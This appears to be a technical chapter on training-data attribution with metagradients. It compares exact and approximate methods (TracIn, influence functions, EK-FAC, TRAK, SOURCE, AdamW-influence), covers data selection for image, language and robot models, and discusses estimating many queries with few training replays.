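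Engstrom and colleagues first tried this on DataComp, a competition in choosing training data. Entrants select from a large pool of images and captions collected from the internet, and all train with the same program. The organisers score each entry by averaging the trained model's results over 38 benchmarks. At the competition's smallest scale, the method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random selection, and it took the lead after a few rounds.

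That is a large improvement, but the target examples came from the same tasks as the benchmarks when those tasks had data outside the test set. The result shows that metagradients can find data suited to known tasks. It is weaker evidence that the selected data are better in general.

They also selected instructions for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, making separate selections for two tests, MMLU and BBH (a set of 23 reasoning tasks). LESS, in the table, is an earlier method for choosing fine-tuning data to suit a particular task.

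| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the instructions | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains over using all the data are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the method helped more on BBH because fine-tuning data affect a model's reasoning more than its knowledge.

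They also saw signs of overfitting, where a selection suits the target examples better than it suits new examples of the same kind. The method had 270,679 counts to adjust and only a handful of target examples, so it could easily favour instructions that happened to help with those few. To limit this, they used separate validation examples to decide how many rounds to run. When scores are used for explanation, a score computed from a few test questions may likewise reflect what helped with their particular wording, even if we call it a measure of "reasoning ability".

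Metagradients can also guide changes that make a model worse. In the previous section's example, corrupted CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%.

### Deciding what data to collect

In DataComp, the candidate examples already exist. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses metagradients to decide which examples people should produce next. The paper is about imitation learning for robots, in which a robot arm learns a task from demonstrations, often recorded by a person steering the arm by remote control. These demonstrations are expensive. They are also hard to record where the robot will work, such as in a home, so developers gather most of them in laboratories and mock kitchens.

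The method begins with a few demonstrations of the target task. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) looks at these and at the scenes available for recording, and proposes related tasks. After people or scripts have recorded a few demonstrations of each proposed task, the collection loop runs:

1. Train the policy that controls the robot for a short time on everything recorded so far.
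2. Compute the metagradient of the loss on the target demonstrations with respect to the weight of each recorded demonstration.
3. Average the scores for each task.
4. Record a new batch of demonstrations for the task with the best average, and return to item 1.

Every so often, the vision-language model receives the tasks ranked by score and proposes new ones. Recomputing the scores after each batch matters because the tenth batch of a useful task usually helps less than the first.

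Dass and colleagues would ideally measure how often the robot succeeds, but that requires running the robot many times and gives no derivative. They instead use the loss on the target demonstrations, which measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrated ones.

The tests in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms, covered three target tasks with 30 rounds of collection each. The final policies succeeded in 68.2%, 69.6% and 56.9% of attempts, an average of 64.9%. When the vision-language model did not receive the ranked list, the average fell to 59.2%. With real robots and four target tasks, the method's average performance was about 25% better than when the demonstrations were spread evenly over tasks proposed by the same vision-language model.

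Eight roboticists also planned the collection for the simulated tasks, with the same information and budget. On average, they did worse than the method and about as well as the even spread. Two experts who planned the collection for the real robots also averaged lower than the method. Individual experts sometimes beat the method on a particular task.

Scoring the tasks worked considerably better than the even spread, but that comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the metagradients. Another scoring method, which trains many policies on different amounts of data and extrapolates the trend, also beat the even spread in the simulator. The metagradient method matched or beat the best alternative on every task in the simulator. Its clearest advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs only one short training run per round, while the extrapolation method needs many.

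Dass and colleagues also averaged the metagradient scores within each dataset that the competing methods had collected in the simulator, and compared these averages with the success rates of the policies trained on the datasets. The rank correlation was 0.75 for one target task, 0.78 for another and −0.23 for the third, placing a book in a caddy. They note that the success rates for the book task lay close together, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The method still did well on this task, although its scores failed to rank the datasets. One reason may be that the recording scenes included an almost identical task, also placing a book in a caddy, which received by far the largest share of the demonstrations and should be easy to find even without accurate scores.

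The scores also come from a different training run than the final policy. For the simulated tasks, each metagradient typically covered only the last 50 to 100 steps of a run of at most 500, whereas the final policy trained for 10,000 steps. This kept the computation to 10–15 minutes per round on four GPUs, but the scores are exact for those steps and only a rough guide to how the demonstrations affect the final policy.

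### Why good selection doesn't validate a single score

These selection results are good evidence that metagradients contain useful information about groups of data. They are much weaker evidence that any one example's score is right, because a selection can succeed even if many of the scores used to make it are wrong.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, half of which improve a measurement by one unit each while the other half worsen it by one unit each. A poor method gets the sign right for only 60% of each half. If we remove every example it marks as harmful, we lose 3,000 harmful examples and 2,000 helpful ones, and the measurement improves by 1,000 units. Removing 5,000 examples at random would leave it unchanged on average. The method therefore clearly succeeds at selecting examples to remove, even though 40% of its scores have the wrong sign.

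Both selection methods can tolerate errors in individual scores. Engstrom and colleagues keep only the signs of the scores. Dass and colleagues average over all the demonstrations of a task, so errors can cancel. This tolerance doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular document taught a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

A failed selection doesn't show that the scores are wrong either, because it can fail for other reasons. For instance, there may have been too few target examples, or a lower loss on the demonstrations may not have made the robot drop fewer cups.

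A high LDS is better evidence about individual scores, since it tests numerical predictions on one fixed run. But it summarises thousands of scores in one number, so even with an LDS of 0.91 over 50,000 images, the score for the one image an investigator cares about could be badly wrong. The investigator can test that score directly by removing only that image and retraining once with the same starting parameters and data order. For a small classifier, repeating this for each of the ten highest-scoring images could take about an hour. For a large language model, even one such run may cost too much, in which case the score of a single document remains an untested prediction.

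## Approximating the metagradient with less computation

An exact metagradient takes as much computation as several training runs, and each query needs its own. The cheaper methods all simplify the same sum. For a model trained by plain gradient descent, the exact score of a training example is

score = −Σₖ ηₖ · ∇f · J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} · gₖ, where Jₜ = I − ηₜHₜ.

The sum runs over every step k whose batch includes the example. Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, gₖ is the gradient of the example's loss at that step, and ∇f is the gradient of the measurement at the end of training. Each J is the Hessian factor that multiplies a change in the parameters at one later step. For a in the two-example model, the sum is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625.

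The product of the J's takes the most computation, because it depends on the curvature at every training step after an example is used. The methods below differ mainly in what they replace this product with.

### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest approximation replaces each J with 1. The score is then the learning rate times the product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, added up over the steps that used the example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea as TracIn. A training step on an example moves the parameters against that example's gradient, which, to a first approximation, lowers the loss on the query by that step's term in the sum.

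With the prediction as the measurement, the gradient products in the two-example model come to 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 for a and −0.125 for b. The value for b is correct, because b has an effect only in the last step, so no later step changes it. The value for a is 0.25 too high, because the second training step halves the effect of the first, but TracIn counts that effect in full.

The two scores add up to 0.75, which is how much the prediction changed during training. TracIn therefore divides this change among the examples that caused it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't predict what would have happened if a had counted more. Using 0.875 as that prediction would overestimate the effect by 40%.

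This accounting works only if each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls these conditions unrealistic, since training on one example at a time would be far too slow. The practical version of TracIn computes gradients at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step, and often for only some of the network's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. In the two-example model, using only the starting state as a checkpoint would give b a score of zero, because b's loss has no slope there. But TracIn is easy to implement and needs only gradients, a loss function and checkpoints, which many training programs save anyway.

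HYDRA, a method from 2021, also removes the curvature. Bae and colleagues describe it as differentiation through the training run with every Hessian set to zero. Under plain gradient descent this again leaves a sum of gradient products, but HYDRA uses the measurement's gradient at the end of training, whereas TracIn uses its gradient at each step. The two agree when the measurement is the prediction, which always has a slope of 1. They differ if we measure the loss on a query with x = 1 and correct answer 2:

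| Method | Effect of a's weight on the query loss |
|---|---|
| Exact metagradient | −0.78 |
| HYDRA | −1.09 |
| TracIn | −1.56 |

TracIn's value is the largest because the query loss was steepest at the start of training, when a's gradient was also largest. HYDRA avoids that error but still counts a's first update in full. It saves more computation than storage because it has to store many intermediate states. Bae and colleagues found in their experiments that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good attribution, which is evidence against both methods.

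### Assuming that training has finished

The inverse-Hessian influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning, skips the training steps and keeps the curvature. It assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. There, the weighted gradients of all the examples add up to zero:

Σᵢ wᵢ∇Lᵢ(θ*) = 0.

If we change the weight of example m slightly, the minimum has to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to that weight gives

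∇Lₘ + H · (dθ*/dwₘ) = 0, so dθ*/dwₘ = −H⁻¹∇Lₘ.

Multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives the score. In the two-example model, the minimum is at θ = 1 and H is 2. The losses on a and b have slopes of −1 and 1 there, so their scores are 0.5 and −0.5.

These differ from the exact 0.625 and −0.125 because the real run stopped after two steps, at θ = 0.75. It began where the model already got b right, and b had little time to exert any pull. At the minimum the starting point no longer matters, and a and b pull equally hard. If training continues, the exact scores approach the formula's:

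| Steps | θ | Exact: a | Exact: b | Gradient products: a | Gradient products: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.594 | −0.344 | 1.469 | −0.531 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.504 | −0.495 | 3.000 | −2.000 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 5.500 | −4.500 |

The sum over steps shows why. Near the minimum, a's slope is about −1 at every step, so each step contributes 0.25. The last step's contribution counts in full, the one before it is halved, the one before that is halved twice, and so on. The total is 0.25 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Adding up these shrinking contributions is the same as dividing by the Hessian. The gradient products don't shrink, so their sum grows for as long as training continues, even though θ has stopped moving.

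For a loss with a single minimum, such as that of a regularized linear model, the formula is exact once training has converged. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has many minima, so where a run ends up depends on where it started. In practice, people compute the gradients and the Hessian at the final parameters and hope these are close enough. In the two-example model, this gives 0.625 and −0.375. The exact match for a is a coincidence. After four steps, the same calculation gives 0.531, but the exact value is 0.594.

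The formula also doesn't account for the order of the data. If the two-example model takes one step on a alone and then one on b alone, the exact scores are 0.375 for a and −0.125 for b. In the opposite order they are 0.5 and 0, because the model has no error on b to correct when b comes first. The formula at the minimum gives 0.5 and −0.5 for either order. Bae and colleagues point out that this matters for models trained in stages, such as a chatbot that first trains on a huge collection of text and then on a much smaller set of conversations. Applied to the two datasets combined, the formula assumes that the final parameters are the best compromise between them, although the second stage may have made the model worse on the first stage's data.

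### Inverting the Hessian of a large network

Even if the assumptions held, nobody could compute H⁻¹ directly for a large network. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes this manageable by using the fact that a layer's gradient is the layer's inputs multiplied by the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. For each layer separately, EK-FAC records how the inputs vary together in one table and how the slopes vary together in another, then combines the two tables to approximate the layer's curvature. For the layer described above, each table has a million entries. Inverting the combination requires inverting only these two small tables. The "eigenvalue correction" then measures the curvature again along each of the directions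 given by the tables, because multiplying the two tables' values can give the wrong curvature.

EK-FAC leaves out the interactions between layers and replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. Exact metagradients can explode where the loss curves downwards, and the approximation avoids this cause of explosion. Its scores stay finite on runs where the exact calculation overflows, though they aren't necessarily accurate.

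A network's loss is also almost flat in many directions. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so directions that barely affect the loss can dominate the score. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature before inverting it. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 10. People often choose λ by trial and error.

TRAK shrinks the gradients instead of simplifying the curvature:

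1. Take the final model and compute the gradient of its output for every training example.
2. Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into, say, a few thousand.
3. Treat the network as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. Training then resembles fitting an ordinary statistical model to the compressed gradients, and the influence formula for such a model is easy to compute.
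4. Repeat this with several trained models and average the scores.

Random compression works because it roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The typical error in a dot product is the product of the two gradients' lengths divided by the square root of the compressed size. With 1,024 numbers, the error is about 3% of the product of the lengths. This is harmless for two very similar examples, but it can hide the weak connections that most training examples have with a query.

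Compression is useful when there are many queries, because the compressed training gradients are small enough to store and each new query needs only its own gradient and a search through the stored ones. The linearized model adds its own error, since TRAK describes the network at the end of training and assumes that its gradients were the same throughout.

### Dividing the run into segments

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE as a compromise between differentiating through every training step and using only the final model. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and curvature stay constant within each one. It estimates these averages from a handful of saved checkpoints (six in their experiments), using EK-FAC for the curvature.

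Constant curvature turns the long product of J's into a simple formula. For a segment of K steps at learning rate η, the effect of an example's gradient along a direction with curvature σ is multiplied by

F(σ) = (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

Take 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so that ηK = 10. The multipliers in the four methods are:

| Curvature σ | Gradient products | SOURCE | Inverse Hessian | Inverse Hessian with damping 0.1 |
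|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

SOURCE agrees with the inverse Hessian in steep directions, where training has had time to settle, and with the gradient products in flat directions, where it has hardly begun to. The inverse Hessian is very inaccurate in flat directions because it describes where the parameters would end up after unlimited training, and 100 steps can't take them that far.

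The last column follows SOURCE quite closely. Bae and colleagues show that damping of 1/(ηK) has roughly the same effect as stopping training after K steps. This gives people who use influence functions a reason for damping and a way to choose its size. It also means that the damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

If there are several segments, SOURCE multiplies an example's effect by e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment, which removes most of the effect in steep directions and preserves it in flat ones. SOURCE can therefore score examples from earlier and later stages of training separately.

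If we treat the two-example run as one segment, we use a's average slope of −1.75 and b's of 0.25 in both steps. With the exact shrinking factor of 0.5, the scores would be 0.656 and −0.094, close to the exact values. SOURCE also replaces 0.5² = 0.25 with e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which changes the scores to 0.55 and −0.08. This approximation is much more accurate in normal training, where the learning rate times the curvature is usually far below 0.5.

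SOURCE averages over the possible orders of the data, so it describes a typical run and doesn't need a record of when each example appeared. It takes about as much computation as running EK-FAC once per checkpoint. In 2024, Bae and colleagues applied SOURCE to models with up to 120 million parameters, while they knew of no exact calculation through the training of a model with more than 300,000.

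### The dispute over influence functions

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared estimates from influence functions with the results of retraining on several networks and datasets. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the test example, and whether training included weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). This was a serious problem because people were using influence functions to explain predictions and had no easy way to tell which explanations were good.

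A reply came in 2022 from a group that included two of the researchers behind SOURCE. Their paper, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the scores often disagree with retraining in neural networks, and investigated why. It divided the disagreement into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- Retraining starts from the original parameters, whereas the formula describes a change made to the finished model.
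- Damping holds the parameters close to where they are, whereas nothing holds back a new training run.
- The formula assumes that the finished model is at a minimum, and it usually isn't.

The other two, the error from using a straight-line estimate and the error from inverting the Hessian approximately, were smaller.

The paper then described a different experiment that the scores predict much better. The experiment starts with the finished model and treats its current outputs as the right answers for all the training data, so the model is already at a minimum of the loss. It then gives one example extra weight and lets the parameters adjust, with a penalty that keeps them near their present values. An influence function with damping approximates the result, so it describes a local response of the finished model.

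In the two-example model, the local response without a penalty is 0.625 for a and −0.375 for b. With damping of 2, which the 1/(ηK) rule gives for this run, the responses are 0.31 and −0.19. The exact scores are 0.625 and −0.125. The local response exaggerates b's importance relative to a's because it is calculated only at the end of training, when b's error is largest.

Both papers can be right, since one tested whether the scores predict the results of retraining and the other identified what they do predict. Random differences between training runs also make the scores look worse in such tests than they should. The local response is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled photographs, which often still conflict with the finished model and stand out.

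An influence score computed at the end of training is a poor guide to where a behaviour came from. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single document and now predicts that document perfectly. The document's gradient is close to zero at the end of training, so its influence score is too, even though the model might never have learned the fact without it. The 2022 paper makes influence functions easier to interpret, but finding out how the model would have turned out without the document still requires a method that tracks the training process.

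### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Following the training run introduces its own errors, which Deng and colleagues classified in May 2026. They studied an efficient version of the sum at the start of this section that approximates the Hessian from the examples' gradients. For each training example, it computes a list of numbers that can be reused for any later query, instead of working backwards from one query.

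They distinguish three levels of error. Configuration-level error arises when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. Algorithm-level error comes from the method's approximations, mainly from using a slope to predict the effect of removing an example. System-level error, which they found to be small, comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat its calculations exactly.

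The main configuration-level error in existing formulas was to assume plain gradient descent, when most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Because Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, a formula for plain gradient descent gives too much weight to parameters with large gradients. It also misses the part of an example's effect that reaches later steps through Adam's two running averages.

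Their correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how a small change affects the parameters and both averages. It needs about three times as much memory and computation per step as the formula for plain gradient descent. The results given earlier for different learning rates came from this corrected formula. Deng and colleagues compared it with the plain formula in the same test, which leaves one example out of one training step. The table gives some of the rank correlations for models trained with AdamW, with step counts calculated from the batch sizes.

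| Model | Learning rate | Training steps | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 78 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00001 | 78 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 48 | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 96 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 48 | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 96 | 0.393 | 0.785 |
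| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 64 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

In the main comparison, the correction improved the correlation by between 10% and 500%. The 500% improvement is the least useful, because it only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090. The results for the two language models are more impressive, with the correlation roughly doubling in most cases. Deng and colleagues also tested the opposite case by training a small network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. There, the plain formula reached a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. So the advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, and neither formula is better in general.

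With the right optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the estimate of how the parameters would change. This error depends on the combination of the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. In the GPT-2 rows, doubling the amount of data, and with it the number of steps, halved the correlation at the higher learning rate but made little difference at the lower one. For the small networks, the rankings of examples used just before the end of training were almost perfectly accurate at all three learning rates tested.

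Scores used to choose training data can estimate an example's effect a limited number of steps ahead instead of at the end of training. Estimating further ahead includes more of the example's real effect but accumulates more error. Deng and colleagues tested several distances on handwritten digits and found that the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

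They also derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's predicted effect without retraining. On two small networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors. If the formula works as well on language models, investigators could use it to identify which individual predictions to distrust, which they can't do with a single overall correlation.

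The study doesn't test MAGIC, the exact method of Ilyas and Engstrom, and leaves it for later work. Some of the findings should still apply to it. An exact metagradient follows the real optimizer and the real Hessian, so it avoids the configuration-level error and part of the algorithm-level error. But it is still a slope, and using a slope to predict the effect of removing training examples should get harder as the learning rate and the length of the run increase. The study can't show how much of the measured error would remain with MAGIC. For GPT-2 and Llama, Deng and colleagues also ran the calculation on small random subsets of the parameters to save memory, which adds an error that an exact method doesn't have.

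### Choosing a method

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods in one setting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and computed the LDS over 50 queries. TrackStar, in the table, is an influence-function method that compresses and rescales gradients to handle very large training sets. The last column converts the ordinary correlations they also report into how often a method would correctly identify which of two retrained models has the higher loss. The conversion assumes that the results follow a bell curve, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

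| Method | LDS | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact metagradient (MAGIC) | 0.983 | about 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | about 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | about 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | about 57% |

Accuracy falls with each further simplification, as the derivations would lead us to expect, but the drop from the exact method to SOURCE is surprisingly large. Part of the drop may come from testing on a single run, which puts methods that predict an average run at a disadvantage, as in Ilyas and Engstrom's comparison. Still, explaining an existing model requires predictions about one run, and here the approximate methods ordered two models only slightly better than guessing would.

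A test with a much shorter run gave a smaller gap. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library that includes AdamW-influence, reports results for GPT-2 trained for 16 steps. The rank correlation with the effects of single removals was 0.845 for AdamW-influence, 0.833 for the exact metagradient and 0.664 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC took about a seventieth of the time.

Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that computing budget and time allow. They add that methods with a reusable store of gradients suit a large number of queries, and that exact differentiation may be best when the precise order of the examples matters or when filtering dangerous knowledge out of a training set. In their biosecurity experiment, removing the 10% of tokens with the highest exact scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062,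 compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. They didn't repeat this with a method that needs less computation, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra accuracy was necessary.

The following table combines their advice with the results above.

| What is available | Number of queries | Accuracy needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, data order and compute for several more runs | One or a few | Reliable scores for individual examples | Exact metagradient |
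| Gradients and Adam's averages from every step of a short run | Many | A good ranking of individual examples | AdamW-influence |
| A handful of checkpoints | A few | A rough ranking for a typical run, or for one stage of training | SOURCE |
| A handful of checkpoints and little time for programming | A few | A first look | TracIn |
| The final model and its training data | A few to hundreds | A rough ranking | EK-FAC |
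| The final model and a very large training set | Thousands | A list of candidates to check by other means | TRAK or TrackStar |

The choice is easier for someone who can plan the training run. Training a small LoRA adapter instead of the whole model reduces the computation every method needs. A developer can also save the gradients during training. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saved compressed gradients for a language model with a billion parameters, which added only 2.6% to the fine-tuning time. For a model that somebody else has already trained, the methods in the last two rows are usually the only options, and they require the training data to be public.

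## Explaining many behaviours with few replays

Each replay of a training run explains one query, so 500 queries take 500 replays. For the small image classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom trained, that is more than five days on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as the exact method for a single query, but further queries added hardly any time, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Ilyas and Engstrom left explaining several queries at once to future work, and Chen and colleagues published an approximate method for this in September 2026.

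### The influence matrix

We can stack the metagradients of all the queries as the rows of a table, with a column for each training example. Chen and colleagues call this table the influence matrix, Y. With 500 queries and 50,000 training images, it holds 25 million scores.

The split into two factors that applies to a single metagradient also applies to the whole table:

Y = VᵀJ.

V contains the query gradients, the slopes of each query's measurement with respect to the final parameters. Computing each gradient takes only one backward pass through the finished network. J lists how much a slight change in each data weight would change each final parameter, and it is far too large to compute.

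A replay computes vᵀJ without writing out J. When v is one query's gradient, the result is that query's row of Y. But v can also combine the gradients of several queries. Because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from 0.7 times one query's gradient plus 0.3 times another's returns 0.7 times the first query's row plus 0.3 times the second's.

In the two-example model, the two queries can be the predictions at x = 1 and x = 2. Their gradients are 1 and 2, and J is (0.625, −0.125).

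| | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Prediction at x = 2 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The lower row is twice the upper one, so a single replay of either query gives us both. This works exactly because the model has only one parameter, so all the rows are multiples of one another. In a large network, query gradients can point in many directions, and a few replays can recover all the rows only approximately.

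### From mixtures back to individual scores

The method of Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of every query at the final parameters.
2. Choose a weight for each query, and add up the gradients with these weights.
3. Replay training once from the combined gradient. The result, u, is the same mixture of the rows of Y.
4. Find how much each row overlaps with u, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
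5. Estimate each row as the closest match that can be built from the mixtures measured so far. This is the row's projection.
6. Return to item 2 until the budget of replays runs out.

We can compute item 4 without knowing the rows it involves. The overlap of a query's row with u equals the query's gradient multiplied by Ju, where Ju is how the final parameters would change if we changed the data weights in the proportions given by u. Forward-mode differentiation can compute Ju by carrying a single derivative through training. One such pass is enough for all the queries, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues credit to Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*.

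In the two-example model, the sum of the two queries has a combined gradient of 3, and replaying it returns u = (1.875, −0.375). The forward pass gives Ju = 1.219, so the overlaps are 1.219 for x = 1 and 2.438 for x = 2. Dividing each overlap by the squared length of u, 3.656, gives 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying u by these fractions gives (0.625, −0.125) and (1.25, −0.25), which are exactly the correct rows.

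Now suppose a larger model has two queries with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their sum is (4, 4), and projecting either row onto it gives (2, 2). The estimate has the right total for each query but no longer shows that the queries depend on different training examples. A second replay with any other mixture would fix this. With 500 queries and 50 replays, the estimates will always lose some such differences, and the choice of mixtures determines which ones.

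### Choosing the mixtures

Chen and colleagues offer two ways of choosing, called MAGE and SPELL, which suit different aims. An invented case with three queries and one replay shows why the aims conflict:

| | Training example 1 | Training example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query A | 10 | 0 |
| Query B | 0 | 1 |
| Query C | 0 | 1 |

If we replay A, we recover the 10 and miss the two 1s. The overall error, which is the length of everything we missed divided by the length of the whole table, is √(2/102), or 14%, even though we have learned nothing about B or C. If we replay B instead, we get B and C exactly right, but the error is 99%.

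MAGE aims for the smallest overall error, so it would replay A. The ideal mixtures for this come from a standard decomposition of Y, which we can't compute without knowing Y, so MAGE uses the query gradients instead. It considers all mixtures whose squared weights add up to 1 and picks the one with the longest combined gradient, then the one with the longest combined gradient among those at right angles to the first, and so on. This is reasonable if queries with similar gradients also have similar rows.

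SPELL is designed to predict retraining about equally well for every query, so it would replay B and C together. Chen and colleagues show that if the exact scores predict retraining well, a query's LDS is roughly the length of its estimated row divided by the length of its true row. This ratio doesn't depend on the row's size, so a query with tiny scores counts as much as one with huge scores. SPELL therefore rescales all the rows to the same length before choosing a mixture. The true lengths are unknown, so SPELL follows MAGE for the first ten replays or the first tenth of the budget, whichever is more, and then uses the lengths of the rows estimated so far. A lower limit on these lengths prevents a query whose row length is badly underestimated from dominating the next mixture.

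### Results for 500 queries

Chen and colleagues also ran all 500 exact replays in both settings, CIFAR-10 and TinyStories, to compare the estimates with the true matrix. The table shows the LDS at a drop fraction of 1%, averaged over all 500 queries.

| Choice of mixtures | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | TinyStories, 50 replays | TinyStories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
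| Random mixtures | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| One query per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Using all 500 replays gives an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories, so SPELL gets about half the accuracy with a fifth of the replays. If the results follow a bell curve, a method with an LDS of 0.45 puts two retrained models in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 87% for an LDS of 0.91. The budget doesn't count the forward-mode pass that goes with each replay, so the running time falls by less than the number of replays does.

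Choosing better mixtures wouldn't help much. When Chen and colleagues chose them using the rescaled version of the true matrix, which nobody would have in practice, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was only 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.52 with 100. The rows differ too much for 100 measurements to describe 500 of them well.

Running a larger share of the replays improves accuracy. In a test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays, SPELL's LDS averaged about 0.70. With the number of replays fixed at 50, accuracy fell as Chen and colleagues added queries. They correctly say that the compute their methods need depends on the number of replays rather than the number of queries, but keeping the same accuracy for more queries takes more replays.

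### How a small error can hide bad explanations

With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE rebuilds the matrix with an overall error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL, but MAGE has the lower LDS, 0.34. As in the three-query example, but on a much larger scale, this happens because the rows differ in length. The longest quarter of the rows accounts for 99.2% of the sum of all squared scores, so an estimate can have a small overall error and still be almost useless for most queries.

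In the test with 1,000 queries and 500 replays, for example, MAGE's overall error was 0.45%, but its average error per query, relative to the length of that query's row, was 45%.

| Queries, by length of row | Error per query, MAGE | Error per query, SPELL | LDS, MAGE | LDS, SPELL | LDS, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 88% | 69% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Second quarter | 87% | 57% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
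| Third quarter | 4% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | under 1% | 52% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

For half of the queries, MAGE matches or nearly matches the exact method, and SPELL is clearly worse. The long rows probably belong to images that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, because a loss close to zero has almost no slope. People investigating a model usually want to explain its mistakes, so MAGE may be the better choice for them even though its average LDS is lower.

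Developers can check for this imbalance before running any replays by comparing the lengths of the query gradients. These ranked the lengths of the rows almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories. Measuring a difference in log-probabilities, which doesn't flatten out in this way, might make the rows more equal in length, but Chen and colleagues tested only losses.

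### Spending a limited budget

Suppose a developer has 500 photographs that a classifier got wrong, and enough computing time for 50 replays. If she wants to know which training images cause mistakes in general, she can average the 500 losses into one measurement and get an exact answer with one replay. Dass and colleagues do much the same for their robots by adding up the loss over all the target demonstrations. The developer could also sort the photographs into 50 kinds of mistake, such as wolves labelled as dogs, and use one replay for the average loss of each kind.

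Queries with the steepest gradients count most in an average loss, so a few extreme photographs can dominate it. The software library by Quirke and colleagues has an option to scale gradients to the same length before averaging. The result is the metagradient of a weighted average in which each photograph has a similar influence.

Averaging doesn't help if she needs a separate explanation for each photograph. She has to choose between exact scores for 50 of them and rough scores for all 500. The bottom row of the LDS table doesn't show how different these options are. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, the 100 queries replayed individually have exact scores, with an LDS of about 0.91, which means the other 400 average only about 0.20. SPELL's 0.45 is an average over queries that all have approximate scores. If someone will act on the individual explanations, 100 reliable ones are more useful than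 500 doubtful ones. This kind of compressed measurement, called sketching, is more useful for searching, for example to find which of the 500 mistakes might share a cause. She can then replay a few of those exactly.

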